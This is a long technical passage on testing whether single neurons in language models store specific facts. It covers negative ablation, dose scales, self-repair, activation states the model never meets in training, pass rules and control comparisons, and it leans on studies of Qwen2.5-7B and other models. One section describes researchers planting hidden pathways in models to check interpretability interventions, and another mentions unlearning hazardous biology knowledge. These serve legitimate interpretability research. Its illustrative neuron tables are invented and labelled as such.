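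*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tested how much the written vector matters. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's state into many features, each with a detector and a written vector, much like a neuron. To make the model fail questions about hazardous biology, the researchers looked for features related to biology and forced them to negative values wherever they were active. Then they kept the detectors but swapped the written vectors for those of random features. In Google's Gemma-2-2b-it, the random vectors worked much less well and did more general damage. In the older Gemma-2b-it, they worked about as well as the real ones, so the selectivity in that model seems to have come from where the researchers intervened.

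### Deleting information and inserting it

Negative ablation is unusual among ablations because the replacement value depends on the original one. The common alternatives are:

| Method | What replaces the activation | Does the replacement depend on the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | no |
| Mean | the neuron's average on some set of texts | no |
| Resample | its activation on another text, drawn at random | no |
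| Counterfactual | its activation on a matched prompt with the relevant detail changed | partly |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage on the task | no |
| Negative | α times its own activation | yes |

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), distinguish two ways a replacement value can harm a model. It can delete information that later layers needed, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. With spoofing, the model may process the prompt as if it were a different one, or the new value may clash with the rest of the state in a combination that never occurred in training.

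Only deletion measures how well the model could do without the component. The solution is to search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so the deletion is complete. If zeroing does more damage than the best constant, the extra damage must come from spoofing, because both replacements remove the same information. The same holds for the mean and for random resampling. A random replacement that is independent of the prompt is a mixture of constants, so on average it cannot do less damage than the best constant.

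They measured the difference in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and Mary gives something to someone, where the model should answer "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11 per cent as much damage as zeroing, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as using the mean. On this reading, about nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from spoofing. The components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks. A single neuron writes much less, so the proportion may be different.

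Zero is a natural resting value for some components and an arbitrary one for others, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* notes, so how much the choice of ablation method matters depends on the component. Pochinkov and colleagues replaced the values of a random half of the channels inside the attention heads of Mistral 7B, most of which rest near zero. The model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60 per cent to 48 with zeros, 50 with means and 51 with each channel's most common value. With values resampled from random or generated text, it fell to between 18 and 27. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five selected attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score on school mathematics problems by 41 points and replacing them with their means lowered it by 36, so both methods led to the same conclusion about those heads.

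A neuron that is silent on most text should likewise give similar results under zero, mean and optimal ablation. Negative ablation instead multiplies the activation by −3, so 4 becomes −12 and 0.1 becomes −0.3. No information is deleted, since a later layer could recover the original exactly by dividing by −3. The damage comes from giving later layers a value with the wrong sign and three times the size, so in Li and Janson's terms it is all spoofing. This damage is good evidence that later layers respond to $w$, but only the measurement at α = 0 directly tests whether they depend on it.

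### Ablation as a dose

How far does a negative multiplier overshoot? Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide a scale for this. They take pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Let the neuron's activation be $a$ on the prompt being tested and $b$ on its partner. The midpoint is $m = (a+b)/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = b - a$. If an experimenter forces the activation to some value $c$, the dose is

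$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - c)}{\Delta}.$$

The dose is +1 when $c = a$ and the activation is unchanged. It is 0 at the midpoint, where the activation no longer distinguishes the two prompts, and −1 when $c = b$, a full swap. Below −1, the intervention pushes the neuron past the value it has on the partner prompt.

The scale applies equally to a multiplier, with $c = \alpha a$. For Obama, the partner could be the same question about someone else. If the neuron is silent there, $b = 0$, so $m = a/2$ and $\Delta = -a$, and therefore

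$$\lambda = \frac{2(a/2 - \alpha a)}{-a} = 2\alpha - 1.$$

Zero ablation is then already a full swap. That makes sense, since setting the neuron to zero gives it exactly the value it has for the other person. A multiplier of −3 gives a dose of −7. If the neuron isn't silent on the partner, the same multiplier gives a different dose. For $a = 4$:

| Multiplier α | Change in the state | Dose if $b = 0$ | Dose if $b = 2$ | Dose if $b = -4$ |
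|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.5 | $-2w$ | 0 | −1 | +0.5 |
| 0 | $-4w$ | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| −1 | $-8w$ | −3 | −7 | −1 |
| −3 | $-16w$ | −7 | −15 | −3 |

Two candidates tested at α = −3 can therefore receive very different doses. Conventional ablations have the same problem. Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 if the reference texts are balanced, but Ahmad and colleagues found that its dose reached a magnitude of 5.1 on individual pairs. This happens because even a small displacement produces a large dose when a pair's contrast is small.

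Their own experiments, in which models judged statements true or false, used doses down to −7, the dose that α = −3 gives when the partner is silent. In each of four models they found one or two "core" neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They measured this preference as the margin between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers, added up over a true statement and its false version. In the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the margin was 18.8. A full swap of its two core neurons reduced it to 8.5, so on average the model still favoured the right answer. The margin was −4.7 at a dose of −3 and −23.4 at −7, where the model preferred the wrong verdict more strongly than it had originally preferred the right one.

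A model that had only lost the information would have ended up near zero. In this task a wrong answer is the exact opposite of the right one, whereas facts about Obama have no single opposite. Still, a low recall score at α = −3 could mean either that the model can no longer identify the person or that something is pushing it firmly towards another answer. The probability of the right answer alone does not show which.

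### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate what a neuron does, because other components often offset part of the damage, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another layer compensated. It also found that late MLP blocks normally lower the score of whichever token the model is about to choose. Self-repair appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly silences parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups.

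In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda describe two mechanisms of self-repair. In the first, if deleting a component makes the state shorter, rescaling enlarges everything that remains. They call the second anti-erasure. Suppose an early component raises a token's score by $x$ and a later one responds by lowering it by $0.7x$, for a net effect of $0.3x$. Removing the early component also removes the later one's response, so the score falls by only $0.3x$ rather than $x$. They also discuss a broader explanation for self-repair, that successive layers keep refining a running guess.

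Alternatively, models may have dormant backups, components that do nothing until another fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that measuring components one at a time in an intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. Its method therefore removes the main components first, then looks for others whose ablation does more damage than it did in the intact model. In GPT-2 small, this recovered the backup heads that earlier researchers had documented for the Mary-and-John task.

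Ahmad and colleagues argue that what looks like a backup switching on is usually a standing opponent that has lost its opposition. Their experiment has two steps. They set the core neurons to a chosen dose, then measure how much some later unit contributes in that altered model, by replacing the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement and recording how far the margin falls. If a backup switched on only when needed, its contribution would stay flat and then rise suddenly. They found roughly a straight line instead:

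$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here $E$ is the unit's contribution to the right verdict, "own" is the part that does not depend on the core, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the unit's link to the core. They call a unit with a negative $\gamma$ a counterweight, because it opposes the core's signal, and a unit with a positive $\gamma$ a relay. The later component in Rushing and Nanda's example is a counterweight in this sense.

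Neuron 13033 in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the strongest case found in that model. Normally it lowers the margin for each statement by about 2.9. At a full swap it lowers the margin by only 0.5, and at a dose of −3 it raises it by about 3.1. The intermediate doses show that the neuron was pushing against the verdict from the start and that this effect shrank as the core's signal did. Comparing only the normal model with the one at −3 would wrongly suggest that a backup had become active.

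Across the four models, 68 of the 81 units that could receive the core's signal had a reliable link to it, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The researchers fitted the lines to three doses and tested them on two intermediate doses, where the predictions were typically off by 9 per cent of a unit's range. The strength of a link also correlated with how well the unit's detector matched the vector that the core writes. This match can be calculated from the weights without running the model.

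The evidence is good, but only for a narrow task, a one-word verdict at a single position. The researchers chose units whose written vectors promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 would probably not hold for a random sample. They acknowledge that their results do not rule out true dormant backups elsewhere. A counterexample would be a component that has no measurable link to the core in the intact model but becomes active under ablation. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the changes they examined. But they swapped the core's activation, which does not necessarily shorten the state as deletion does, and they say that this result does not carry over to deletion. Rushing and Nanda's explanation may therefore still hold for zero ablation.

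The straight line is reliable only for doses between −1 and +1. Only 10 of the 68 units stayed on it beyond a full swap, and the responses eventually levelled off. For neuron 13033, the line predicts a contribution of about 6.3 at a dose of −7, but the measured value was 4.4, hardly more than at −5. If a candidate is silent on the partner prompt, the reliable range corresponds to multipliers between 0 and 1. Negative multipliers, which make up about three-quarters of the range from 1 to −3, all lie outside it. We therefore cannot calculate the neuron's contribution at 1 from the damage at −3, for instance by dividing by four.

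### The case for going below zero

Self-repair is one reason to use negative multipliers. If later components cancel 70 per cent of a neuron's contribution, zeroing the neuron may produce a loss too small to detect, and a filter based on zeroing would wrongly reject it. A negative multiplier changes the contribution more, which can make the loss detectable. Redundancy is another reason. If ten neurons write similar vectors and contribute equally, zeroing one removes only a tenth of the signal, while a multiplier of −3 removes four-tenths.

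Farrell and colleagues give the clearest example of an effect that zeroing missed. One feature in Gemma-2b-it was active on text about evolution and natural selection. The model correctly answered a multiple-choice question about antibiotic resistance in bats with a probability above 0.99. Setting the feature to 0 made no noticeable difference, and setting it to −5 made very little. Between −10 and −15 the probability of the right answer began to fall, and by about −18 to −20 the model gave a wrong answer with a probability above 0.99. Its ability to predict ordinary text barely changed, and its answers to unrelated questions did not get worse until the value fell below −30. Farrell and colleagues concluded that negative values were necessary for removing knowledge in this way.

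They also used negative values as a kind of early trust filter. For each question, they took the 20 features that seemed to contribute most to the right answer, set each to −20, and kept those that changed the answer. They then discarded features that caused more than a few errors on 300 unrelated questions, and then the 3 to 5 per cent that badly damaged general text prediction. On the older Gemma model, the features this method chose had slightly fewer side effects than those chosen by ranking features by how often they were active.

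They also found that setting an active feature to a fixed negative value removed about as much knowledge as multiplying it by a negative number, with fewer side effects, especially when they changed several features at once. A multiplier changes the activation most where it is already largest, whereas a fixed value limits how negative the feature can become.

But the bat question also shows why a large effect is hard to interpret. A model that had lost the answer should have spread its probability across the four options, but this one put almost all of it on a wrong one. When Farrell and colleagues put the options in all 24 orders, the model failed on 19 of them. They say it is unclear whether such interventions destroy knowledge or replace it with something else. If zeroing the feature leaves the answer intact, the model evidently doesn't need the feature to answer, and a failure at −20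 shows only that the model is sensitive to a strong push in that direction.

### States the model never meets

The main objection to negative multipliers is that they can put the model in a state that no text would produce. Activations in Qwen2.5-7B can be negative, but if a neuron normally ranges from 0 to 5, an activation of −12 is far outside anything the later layers received in training. Researchers could check for this by recording each candidate's smallest and largest activation over a large body of text and noting the multiplier at which ablation pushes the activation outside that range.

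*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) warned that fixing a unit at a value it rarely takes would probably do drastic damage to a network. More recently, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that several standard interventions move a model's states away from the ones it naturally has. Even copying single coordinates from one natural state into another will eventually create unnatural combinations, although each value is ordinary on its own. Moving away from natural states can be harmless if later layers ignore the direction of the change, but it can also activate computations that the model does not otherwise use.

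Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models, including Qwen2.5-7B, so that they would know when this had happened. Each pathway became active only when an intervention pushed the later state beyond what the test prompts could produce. They then ran about 1.4 million interventions meant to change the model's answer, such as turning "he" into "she". When an intervention succeeded, they switched off the planted pathway. If the answer changed back, the intervention had worked through a mechanism that the model never used on those prompts.

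On the pronoun task, distrusting interventions that produced the most unusual states was worse than guessing, because interventions that worked through a hidden pathway tended to stay closer to natural states than those that worked normally. A better test was to rerun the model while holding every later neuron within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer. If the effect disappears, it depended on abnormal activity. This test separated the two kinds of successful intervention well when the hidden pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

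It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did for one method on a grammar task. But that method searches for a direction that changes the answer while avoiding the directions that normally carry the information, so it is unusually likely to find an unusual route. None of the experiments used negative ablation on a single neuron.

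Negative ablation may be more exposed to the problem in one respect. Liu and Chen counted an intervention as a success only if it produced a particular answer, whereas a trust filter looks for a failure of recall, and there are many more ways to make a model fail than to make it give a specified answer. To check for this, an experimenter could adapt their test by setting α to −3, holding the later neurons within the ranges they have on ordinary prompts about people, and seeing whether recall of facts about Obama returns. If it does, the loss at −3 came from abnormal activity in the later neurons, and the candidate would need other evidence in its favour, such as a loss at α = 0.

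## The pass rule: from an ablation curve to a verdict

Lowering the multiplier step by step gives two curves for each candidate, one for recall of the target and one for recall of the control. A pass rule turns these curves into a yes or a no. Yona and colleagues lowered the multiplier, α, from 1 to −3 in 20 steps. If that means 20 evenly spaced values, the closest to zero is −0.05, which nearly silences the neuron. Their sweep could therefore show the effect of silencing each neuron as well as reversing it, but they quote only the scores at the two ends of the sweep.

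### Scoring recall

The raw measurement is the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer. This is hard to interpret on its own because some answers are easy to guess. If a question asks for the nationality of a stranger with an English name, a model may well favour "American". Yona and colleagues therefore replace the subject's name with a few names that the model has not seen, and use the average log-probability of the same answer as the reference point for the scale.

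They describe the score in words and print no formula. A natural reconstruction is

$$R(\alpha) = \frac{L(\alpha) - L_0}{L(1) - L_0},$$

where $L(\alpha)$ is the average log-probability of the right answers about the target at multiplier α, and $L_0$ is the average with unseen names. This retention score is 1 for the unmodified model and 0 when the real name helps no more than an unseen one. It becomes negative if ablation makes the right answer less likely than it would be for a stranger. The description leaves open whether $L_0$ comes from the unmodified model or the ablated one, though the two should be close unless the ablation disturbs the model in general.

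Because the scale is logarithmic, retention is not the share of the probability that remains. With $p_1$ for the probability of the right answer in the unmodified model and $p_0$ for its probability with an unseen name, the formula gives

$$p(\alpha) = p_0 \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{R(\alpha)}.$$

If $p_1$ is 50 per cent and $p_0$ is 1 per cent, a retention of 0.5 means a probability of about 7 per cent, so a filter that requires retention to fall by half requires quite a large drop in probability. But if the name hardly helps, with $p_1$ at 30 per cent and $p_0$ at 25 per cent, a retention of 0.5 means a probability of 27.4 per cent. The model then appears to have lost half of its knowledge, although the probability has fallen by only 2.6 percentage points.

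The second case may be common. Yona and colleagues asked the unmodified model two questions about each of the 131 accepted subjects. The first token of a right answer was among the model's five most likely tokens for only 109 of these 262 questions, which appear to cover 79 subjects. If the ablation test used the same questions, it measured a decline in answers that the model was already unlikely to give for the other 52 subjects. A simple precaution before ablating is to drop any question for which the real name makes little difference.

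Most of the study's metrics also use only the first token of an answer, as its authors acknowledge, so "New" would earn credit for both New York and New Jersey.

### The Obama neuron and the missing thresholds

Almost any reasonable rule would keep this neuron, because at α = −3 retention for Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while retention for Trump, the control, fell only to 0.996. With the first pair of invented probabilities above, the probability of the right answer would drop from 50 per cent to 1.6 per cent for Obama and from 50 to 49 per cent for Trump.

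The thresholds matter for candidates with less clear curves. Yona and colleagues applied the same criterion to all 200 candidates, and 131 passed. They require a substantial loss on the target but do not say how large it must be, how far the control may fall, or what they measured to detect collapse. They name Trump as the control for Obama but give no control for Texas or *The Shining*. It is also unclear whether the verdict depends on the curve's last point, its lowest point or its shape.

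Two other passages in the paper make the rule harder to determine. The appendix gives thresholds for the injection test, which the methods section calls a trust filter. Injecting the right neuron must restore at least 30 per cent of the probability that the answer has when the real name is present. It must also beat both no injection and the wrong neuron by at least 5 percentage points on the same scale. These thresholds cannot have produced the list of 131, because only 75 of the 131 meet them.

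The appendix that contains the list attributes the verdict to automated checks, such as location in an early layer, sensitivity to negative ablation, and the absence of collapse. The first check is a problem because, if the filter rejects neurons in late layers, the accepted neurons will lie in early layers by construction, and their location is not evidence of where a model identifies who a name refers to. The check could have changed little in Qwen2.5-7B, where only two candidates, those for *Power* and *Saw*, lie outside layers 0 to 5, and both failed. It also doesn't affect the finding that most *candidates* are in early layers, since the ranking comes before the filter. It could matter much more in other model families, whose candidates tend to lie deeper.

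The paper's text does not give enough detail to reproduce the 200 verdicts. The public code repository it links to is the place to look for the exact checks and thresholds.

### What the published map shows

Sorting the published verdicts by layer gives these counts:

| Layer | Candidates | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 59 | 41 | 69% |
| 2 | 62 | 43 | 69% |
| 3 | 35 | 26 | 74% |
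| 4 | 18 | 13 | 72% |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 22 and 27 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The pass rate is nearly flat from layer 1 to layer 4, but all 16 candidates in layer 0 failed. Outside layer 0, 71 per cent of candidates passed. If those in layer 0 had the same chance of passing, the probability of all 16 failing would be about two in a billion.

One explanation is that these neurons respond only to the last word of a name. Several of the 16 names end in a word that reveals little about the subject, such as "Region" in Brussels Capital Region, "America" in Confederate States of America and "I" in James VI and I. This doesn't fit every case, because the list also includes Apollo, Gautama Buddha and George W. Bush, whose last words are informative. Another explanation is that one of the automated checks excludes layer 0 altogether, even though neurons there can matter. In Qwen3-8B, a related model, the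 top neuron for London is in layer 0, and ablating it causes a strong drop in recall.

By category, 26 of 48 people passed, 56 of 82 places, 4 of 6 organisations and 45 of 64 other subjects, most of them titles of films and television series. Yona and colleagues report better coverage for popular subjects, but within this list fame predicts passing poorly. China, Italy, Berlin and California failed, while Mali, Idaho and Nebraska passed. Perhaps the model has more redundant neurons for the subjects that appear most often in its training data.

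Many of the titles are also ordinary words, and the neurons for *Up*, *Cars*, *Seven* and *Rent* all passed. Suppressing a neuron that responds to the capitalised word "Up" would presumably harm recall about the film but not about Trump, so the filter would accept the neuron whether it is specific to the film or just to the word. A control containing the same word, such as *Up in the Air*, would help distinguish the two cases. The same doubt applies to first names, since the neurons for David, Paul and Peter also passed.

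Three neurons appear twice in the list. The neuron for Japan and the Empire of Japan passed both times, as did the one for Madrid and Atlético de Madrid. The Troy neuron passed once and failed once. The 131 passes therefore belong to 129 different neurons.

A verdict therefore applies to a specific pair of neuron and target, and it depends on the control. If the researchers had used the Empire of Japan as the control for Japan's neuron, the neuron would probably have failed, because suppressing it damages recall about both.

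### Pass counts in other models

Yona and colleagues ran the same procedure on other models, again with one candidate for each of the 200 subjects:

| Model | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 123 | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 20% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 19% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 17% |

The instruction-tuned model's totals are close to the original's, as expected when the two share 190 of their top 200 neurons. The paper doesn't report how many individual verdicts agree, which would be more informative than the totals.

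The published figure of 42 for Qwen3-8B counts only subjects that passed the filter and about which the model could also answer a question correctly. The nearest equivalent for Qwen2.5-7B is probably 79. The comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy in Qwen3-8B, so Yona and colleagues openly substitute London and Paris, which separate more cleanly. However, a researcher who chooses the pair after seeing the curves can make almost any model look more selective than it is.

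The table doesn't explain the drop outside the Qwen family. The other models may have fewer neurons of this kind. But thresholds that suit Qwen2.5-7B may be too strict for models that spread the same information over more neurons, and a check for early layers would reject some deeper candidates regardless of their function.

In the OLMo-7B example that Yona and colleagues plot, ablation lowers the control curve as well as the target curve, and they suggest that the neurons found in this model may be less selective. Yet 37 OLMo-7B neurons passed. Either the plotted neuron is not one of the 37, or the rule allows a fair amount of damage to the control.

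### Why collapse needs its own check

A broken model fails every question, including the ones about the target, and silencing very few neurons can break a model. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, studied two models that describe images in words. They ranked the neurons of LLaVA-1.5-7B by how active they were and silenced them one after another from the top. The model broke at the fifth neuron, with perplexity on pictures of dogs rising from 2.2 to about 8,800 and the output becoming empty or repetitive. Silencing the same five neurons was enough to break the model on all ten kinds of object tested, while silencing equal numbers of random neurons had a negligible effect. The other model, InstructBLIP, collapsed only after at least 1,200 neurons were silenced.

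The breakdown came in two stages. Ablating the first four neurons left LLaVA's perplexity stable, but its descriptions matched the pictures less and less. Their CLIP score, a standard measure of how well a text fits an image, fell from 31 to 21. Scores below about 22 are no better than those for texts and images paired at random. At this stage the output also contained stray fragments such as "archivi". Lu and colleagues therefore count a model as collapsed only if perplexity rises tenfold in one step and the CLIP score is 22 or lower. A check based on perplexity alone would have missed the first stage.

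They also silenced neurons in the part of LLaVA that processes images. With 17 to 30 per cent of these neurons silenced, the model still wrote fluently and its perplexity rose only a few-fold, but its descriptions no longer matched the pictures. A trust filter should likewise look for fluent text that lacks the relevant facts.

Text-only models can break just as suddenly. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 of them for the smallest set of units whose removal raises perplexity at least tenfold. These units are mostly single coordinates of an MLP block's output, not neurons in the sense used here, but the lesson also applies to neurons. In one 70-billion-parameter model, removing three units was enough. When asked "What is the capital of France?", the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one unit masked, 0.46 with two masked and 0.000005 with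 all three masked. Masking all three damages the model's predictions in general, but someone who tested only that question might conclude that the units store the capital of France.

The danger varies between models. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B depend critically on a few individual weights. In five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a small Qwen2.5, zeroing the largest weights in the corresponding positions had no measurable effect. These models may still have such weights, since size alone may be the wrong way to find them. Even so, a candidate's safety in one model is no evidence of its safety in another.

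A comparison with a control catches a general collapse, because a model that produces only gibberish also fails the questions about Trump. It can miss a collapse limited to prompts about the target. Ablating a neuron that is active on Obama's name but not on Trump's could wreck the model's output on the Obama prompt and leave the Trump prompt unaffected. The two curves would then look exactly like specific amnesia. Perplexity on general text would miss this too, because such text seldom mentions Obama.

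The check should therefore include text that mentions the target but requires no knowledge of it, such as "Barack Obama sat down and ordered a cup of coffee." If the ablated model can no longer predict the end of that sentence, it has lost more than facts about Obama. Yona and colleagues report that the model continues prompts fluently after ablation, which is the right thing to look for, but they give no measurement.

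*FearCaut-Qwen* gives a fully specified check for facial emotions. The researchers tested how strongly they could steer a model towards or away from an emotion while keeping it usable. They required its accuracy, averaged over the emotions, to be at least 85 per cent of the original and at least 0.519. They also rejected any setting at which the target emotion made up more than 80 per cent of all answers, because a model that answers "fear" to every picture would label every frightened face correctly without distinguishing fear from other emotions. No setting they tested for sadness met these requirements.

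### A rule with three thresholds

These pieces fit into an explicit rule. Keep a candidate if, at α = −3:

- retention on the target is at most 0.5;
- retention on the worst-affected control is at least 0.9;
- perplexity on neutral sentences, including some that name the target, is at most twice its original value.

The numbers are illustrative, and no study cited here uses this exact combination. All three conditions must hold at the same multiplier. Otherwise a candidate could pass because ablating it damages the target at −3, where the model is already breaking down, and leaves the controls intact at −0.5, where the ablation has no effect.

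Here are four invented neurons. Each cell gives retention on the target, retention on the worst control, and the factor by which perplexity rose.

| Neuron | α = 0 | α = −1 | α = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 / 1.00 / 1.0 | 0.45 / 0.99 / 1.0 | 0.12 / 0.98 / 1.1 |
| B | 0.85 / 0.97 / 1.0 | 0.60 / 0.90 / 1.1 | 0.30 / 0.72 / 1.3 |
| C | 0.97 / 1.00 / 1.0 | 0.88 / 1.00 / 1.0 | 0.65 / 0.99 / 1.0 |
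| D | 0.92 / 0.99 / 1.0 | 0.48 / 0.97 / 1.7 | 0.05 / 0.93 / 8.0 |

A resembles the Obama neuron. B harms its target but also something else, C has a weak but very selective effect, and D disrupts the model's language whenever the target's name appears. Changing one part of the rule at a time gives these verdicts:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | keep | reject | reject | reject |
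| Target retention at most 0.7 | keep | reject | keep | reject |
| Target retention at most 0.1 | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Control retention at least 0.7 | keep | keep | reject | reject |
| Perplexity up to ten times the original | keep | reject | reject | keep |
| All three conditions met at any one of the three multipliers | keep | reject | reject | keep |
| Measured at α = 0, with target retention at most 0.9 | keep | keep | reject | reject |

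The verdict on every neuron except A depends on the choice of threshold, and even A fails if the target threshold is strict enough. The Obama neuron, at 0.123, would also fail that stricter threshold. D passes under the limit that Qin and colleagues use to define collapse, a tenfold rise in perplexity. That limit suits a search for catastrophic failure, but a trust filter needs a lower one because a model can be badly impaired well before its perplexity rises that much.

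D also passes if the rule accepts any multiplier at which all the conditions hold. This version is more sensitive, because the multiplier needed to produce an effect varies between neurons, but it also gives each candidate a chance to pass at every step, or 20 chances in a sweep of 20 steps.

B is the hardest case to judge. With the neuron silenced, recall of the target falls to 0.85 and the worst control stays at 0.97, so B looks reasonably specific. At a multiplier of −3, however, the control falls to 0.72. B may serve both behaviours, with silencing too weak to reveal it, or it may serve only the target, with the large reversed signal disturbing a computation that B doesn't normally affect. The curves can't distinguish these possibilities, so a strict rule will sometimes reject a genuine neuron for damage that only the strong multiplier causes.

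How the rule combines several controls can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose B has four controls, with retentions of 0.72, 0.99, 1.00 and 1.00. Their average is 0.93, so B passes a rule that uses the average and fails one that uses the lowest. *CRANE* (2026), a study of neurons tied to particular languages, uses the worst case, comparing the loss in the target language with the largest loss in any other. Using the worst case is usually better for a trust filter, because averaging over many irrelevant controls can hide serious damage to a closely related one. But the worst of many noisy measurements will look bad by chance, so a long list of controls needs a more lenient threshold or more questions for each control.

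*FearCaut-Qwen* requires ablation to damage the target more than it damages the other emotions on average, which amounts to a ratio above 1. If we count only the worst-affected control, the invented neurons' ratios at −3 are 44 for A, 2.5 for B, 35 for C and about 14 for D, so all four exceed 1. C scores nearly as high as A, although ablating it does far less to the target, because its effect on the control is close to zero. A neuron can also pass despite considerable damage to the control, as long as the damage to the target is greater. If Yona and colleagues used a relative criterion of this kind, it would explain how 37 neurons could pass in OLMo-7B even if ablating them lowered the control curves too.

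## Which comparisons show that an effect is specific

A pass rule limits how much harm to a control is acceptable, but it doesn't specify which control to use. One option is to ablate the candidate, say the Obama neuron, and test recall about somebody else, which shows whether the damage is confined to the target. Another is to ablate a different neuron and test recall about Obama, which shows whether the damage depends on the candidate. A claim of specificity needs both comparisons, and each has easy versions that almost any strongly active neuron would pass.

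### Distant targets and close relatives

Trump is quite a demanding control for Obama. Both were presidents of the United States, so suppressing a neuron for American presidents, politicians or people in general should damage recall about both. If recall about Trump survives, the experimenter can set these explanations aside, along with a general collapse of the model. But the neuron might still respond to Democrats, to the Obama family or just to the word "Obama". Joe Biden would be a good control for the first possibility and Michelle Obama for the other two.

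For a target such as Texas, Trump is much less useful. Suppose a researcher ablates the top neuron for Texas at a multiplier of −3 and gets these invented figures:

| Recall about | Retention |
|---|---|
| Texas (target) | 0.20 |
| Donald Trump | 0.99 |
| Paris | 0.97 |
| Oklahoma | 0.35 |

With the earlier illustrative thresholds of 0.5 for the target and 0.9 for the control, the neuron passes if the control is Trump or Paris and fails if it is Oklahoma. It seems to help the model recall facts about several American states. The find still has value, but "Texas neuron" is the wrong name. The researcher could test the neuron again with a group of states as the target and Canadian provinces as the controls.

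In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons tied to the culture of a single country. They suppressed each country's neurons in six models and ranked 16 cultures by how much accuracy the models lost on questions about them. Suppressing the neurons selected for Mexico reduced accuracy most on questions about Mexico, which had an average rank of 1.17 across the models. Spain came next, at 3.83. A researcher who had used only South Korea as the control would probably have missed the connection to Spain.

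Controls closely related to the target can also cause the filter to reject a genuine neuron. If ablating the Obama neuron stops the model from naming Michelle Obama's husband, it has damaged knowledge about Barack Obama, even though the question is about Michelle. Control questions about a close relative should have answers that don't involve the target.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) provides a systematic way to find close controls. It introduced ROME, a method that rewrites a single fact in a model's weights, and CounterFact, a test set of 21,919 such rewrites. Each rewrite comes with nearby subjects for which the original answer is also correct. If the rewrite changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, the controls are other native speakers of French, such as Montesquieu. In an ablation study, these controls would expose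 a neuron that promotes the word "French" regardless of whom the question is about.

### Other facts about the same subject

An experimenter can also keep the subject and change the question. Whether the other questions count as targets or controls depends on what the neuron is claimed to encode. If the claim is that it encodes Obama, ablating it should damage recall of both his birthplace and his party. If the claim covers only his birthplace, questions about his party are controls, and ablation should not affect the answers.

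*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for the narrower kind of claim. For cities, it covers country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. Huang, Wu and colleagues chose attributes that are related to different degrees. For example, a city's country determines its continent, while latitude and longitude are almost unrelated but have answers of the same form.

The test replaces part of the model's internal state for one city with the corresponding part for another. Suppose the part supposedly represents the continent. The model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the experimenter inserts the value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. The same replacement in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as French. *Cause* is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended, *Iso* is the average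 share in which the other attributes stay as they were, and the overall score is

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

Scoring Cause and Iso together was an advance because it stops studies from reporting a strong effect without its side effects. But averaging them scores extreme cases too highly. Replacing something irrelevant changes no answers, so Cause is 0, Iso is 1 and the score is 0.5. Replacing everything the model knows about the city changes all the answers, so Cause is 1, Iso is about 0 and the score is again about 0.5. A part that scores 0.75 on both measures is far more useful than either, but its average is only 0.75. CounterFact's overall score avoids this problem by using a harmonic mean, which is zero if any component is zero. A pass rule with a separate threshold for each condition also avoids it.

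Huang and colleagues used the benchmark to compare several methods on Llama 2 7B. The best one searched for directions spread across many neurons and trained them on both requirements at once. Huang and a co-author, Atticus Geiger, later contributed to the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025, a wider collection of tests. Four of the six tasks in the cross-ablation study described below come from that collection.

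### Control prompts on which the neuron is active

Multiplying a neuron's activation hardly changes the model's state on a prompt where the neuron is inactive, so a control prompt of that kind is almost certain to show little change, whether or not the effect is specific. One remedy is to mention the target in the control prompt, which makes the neuron more likely to be active.

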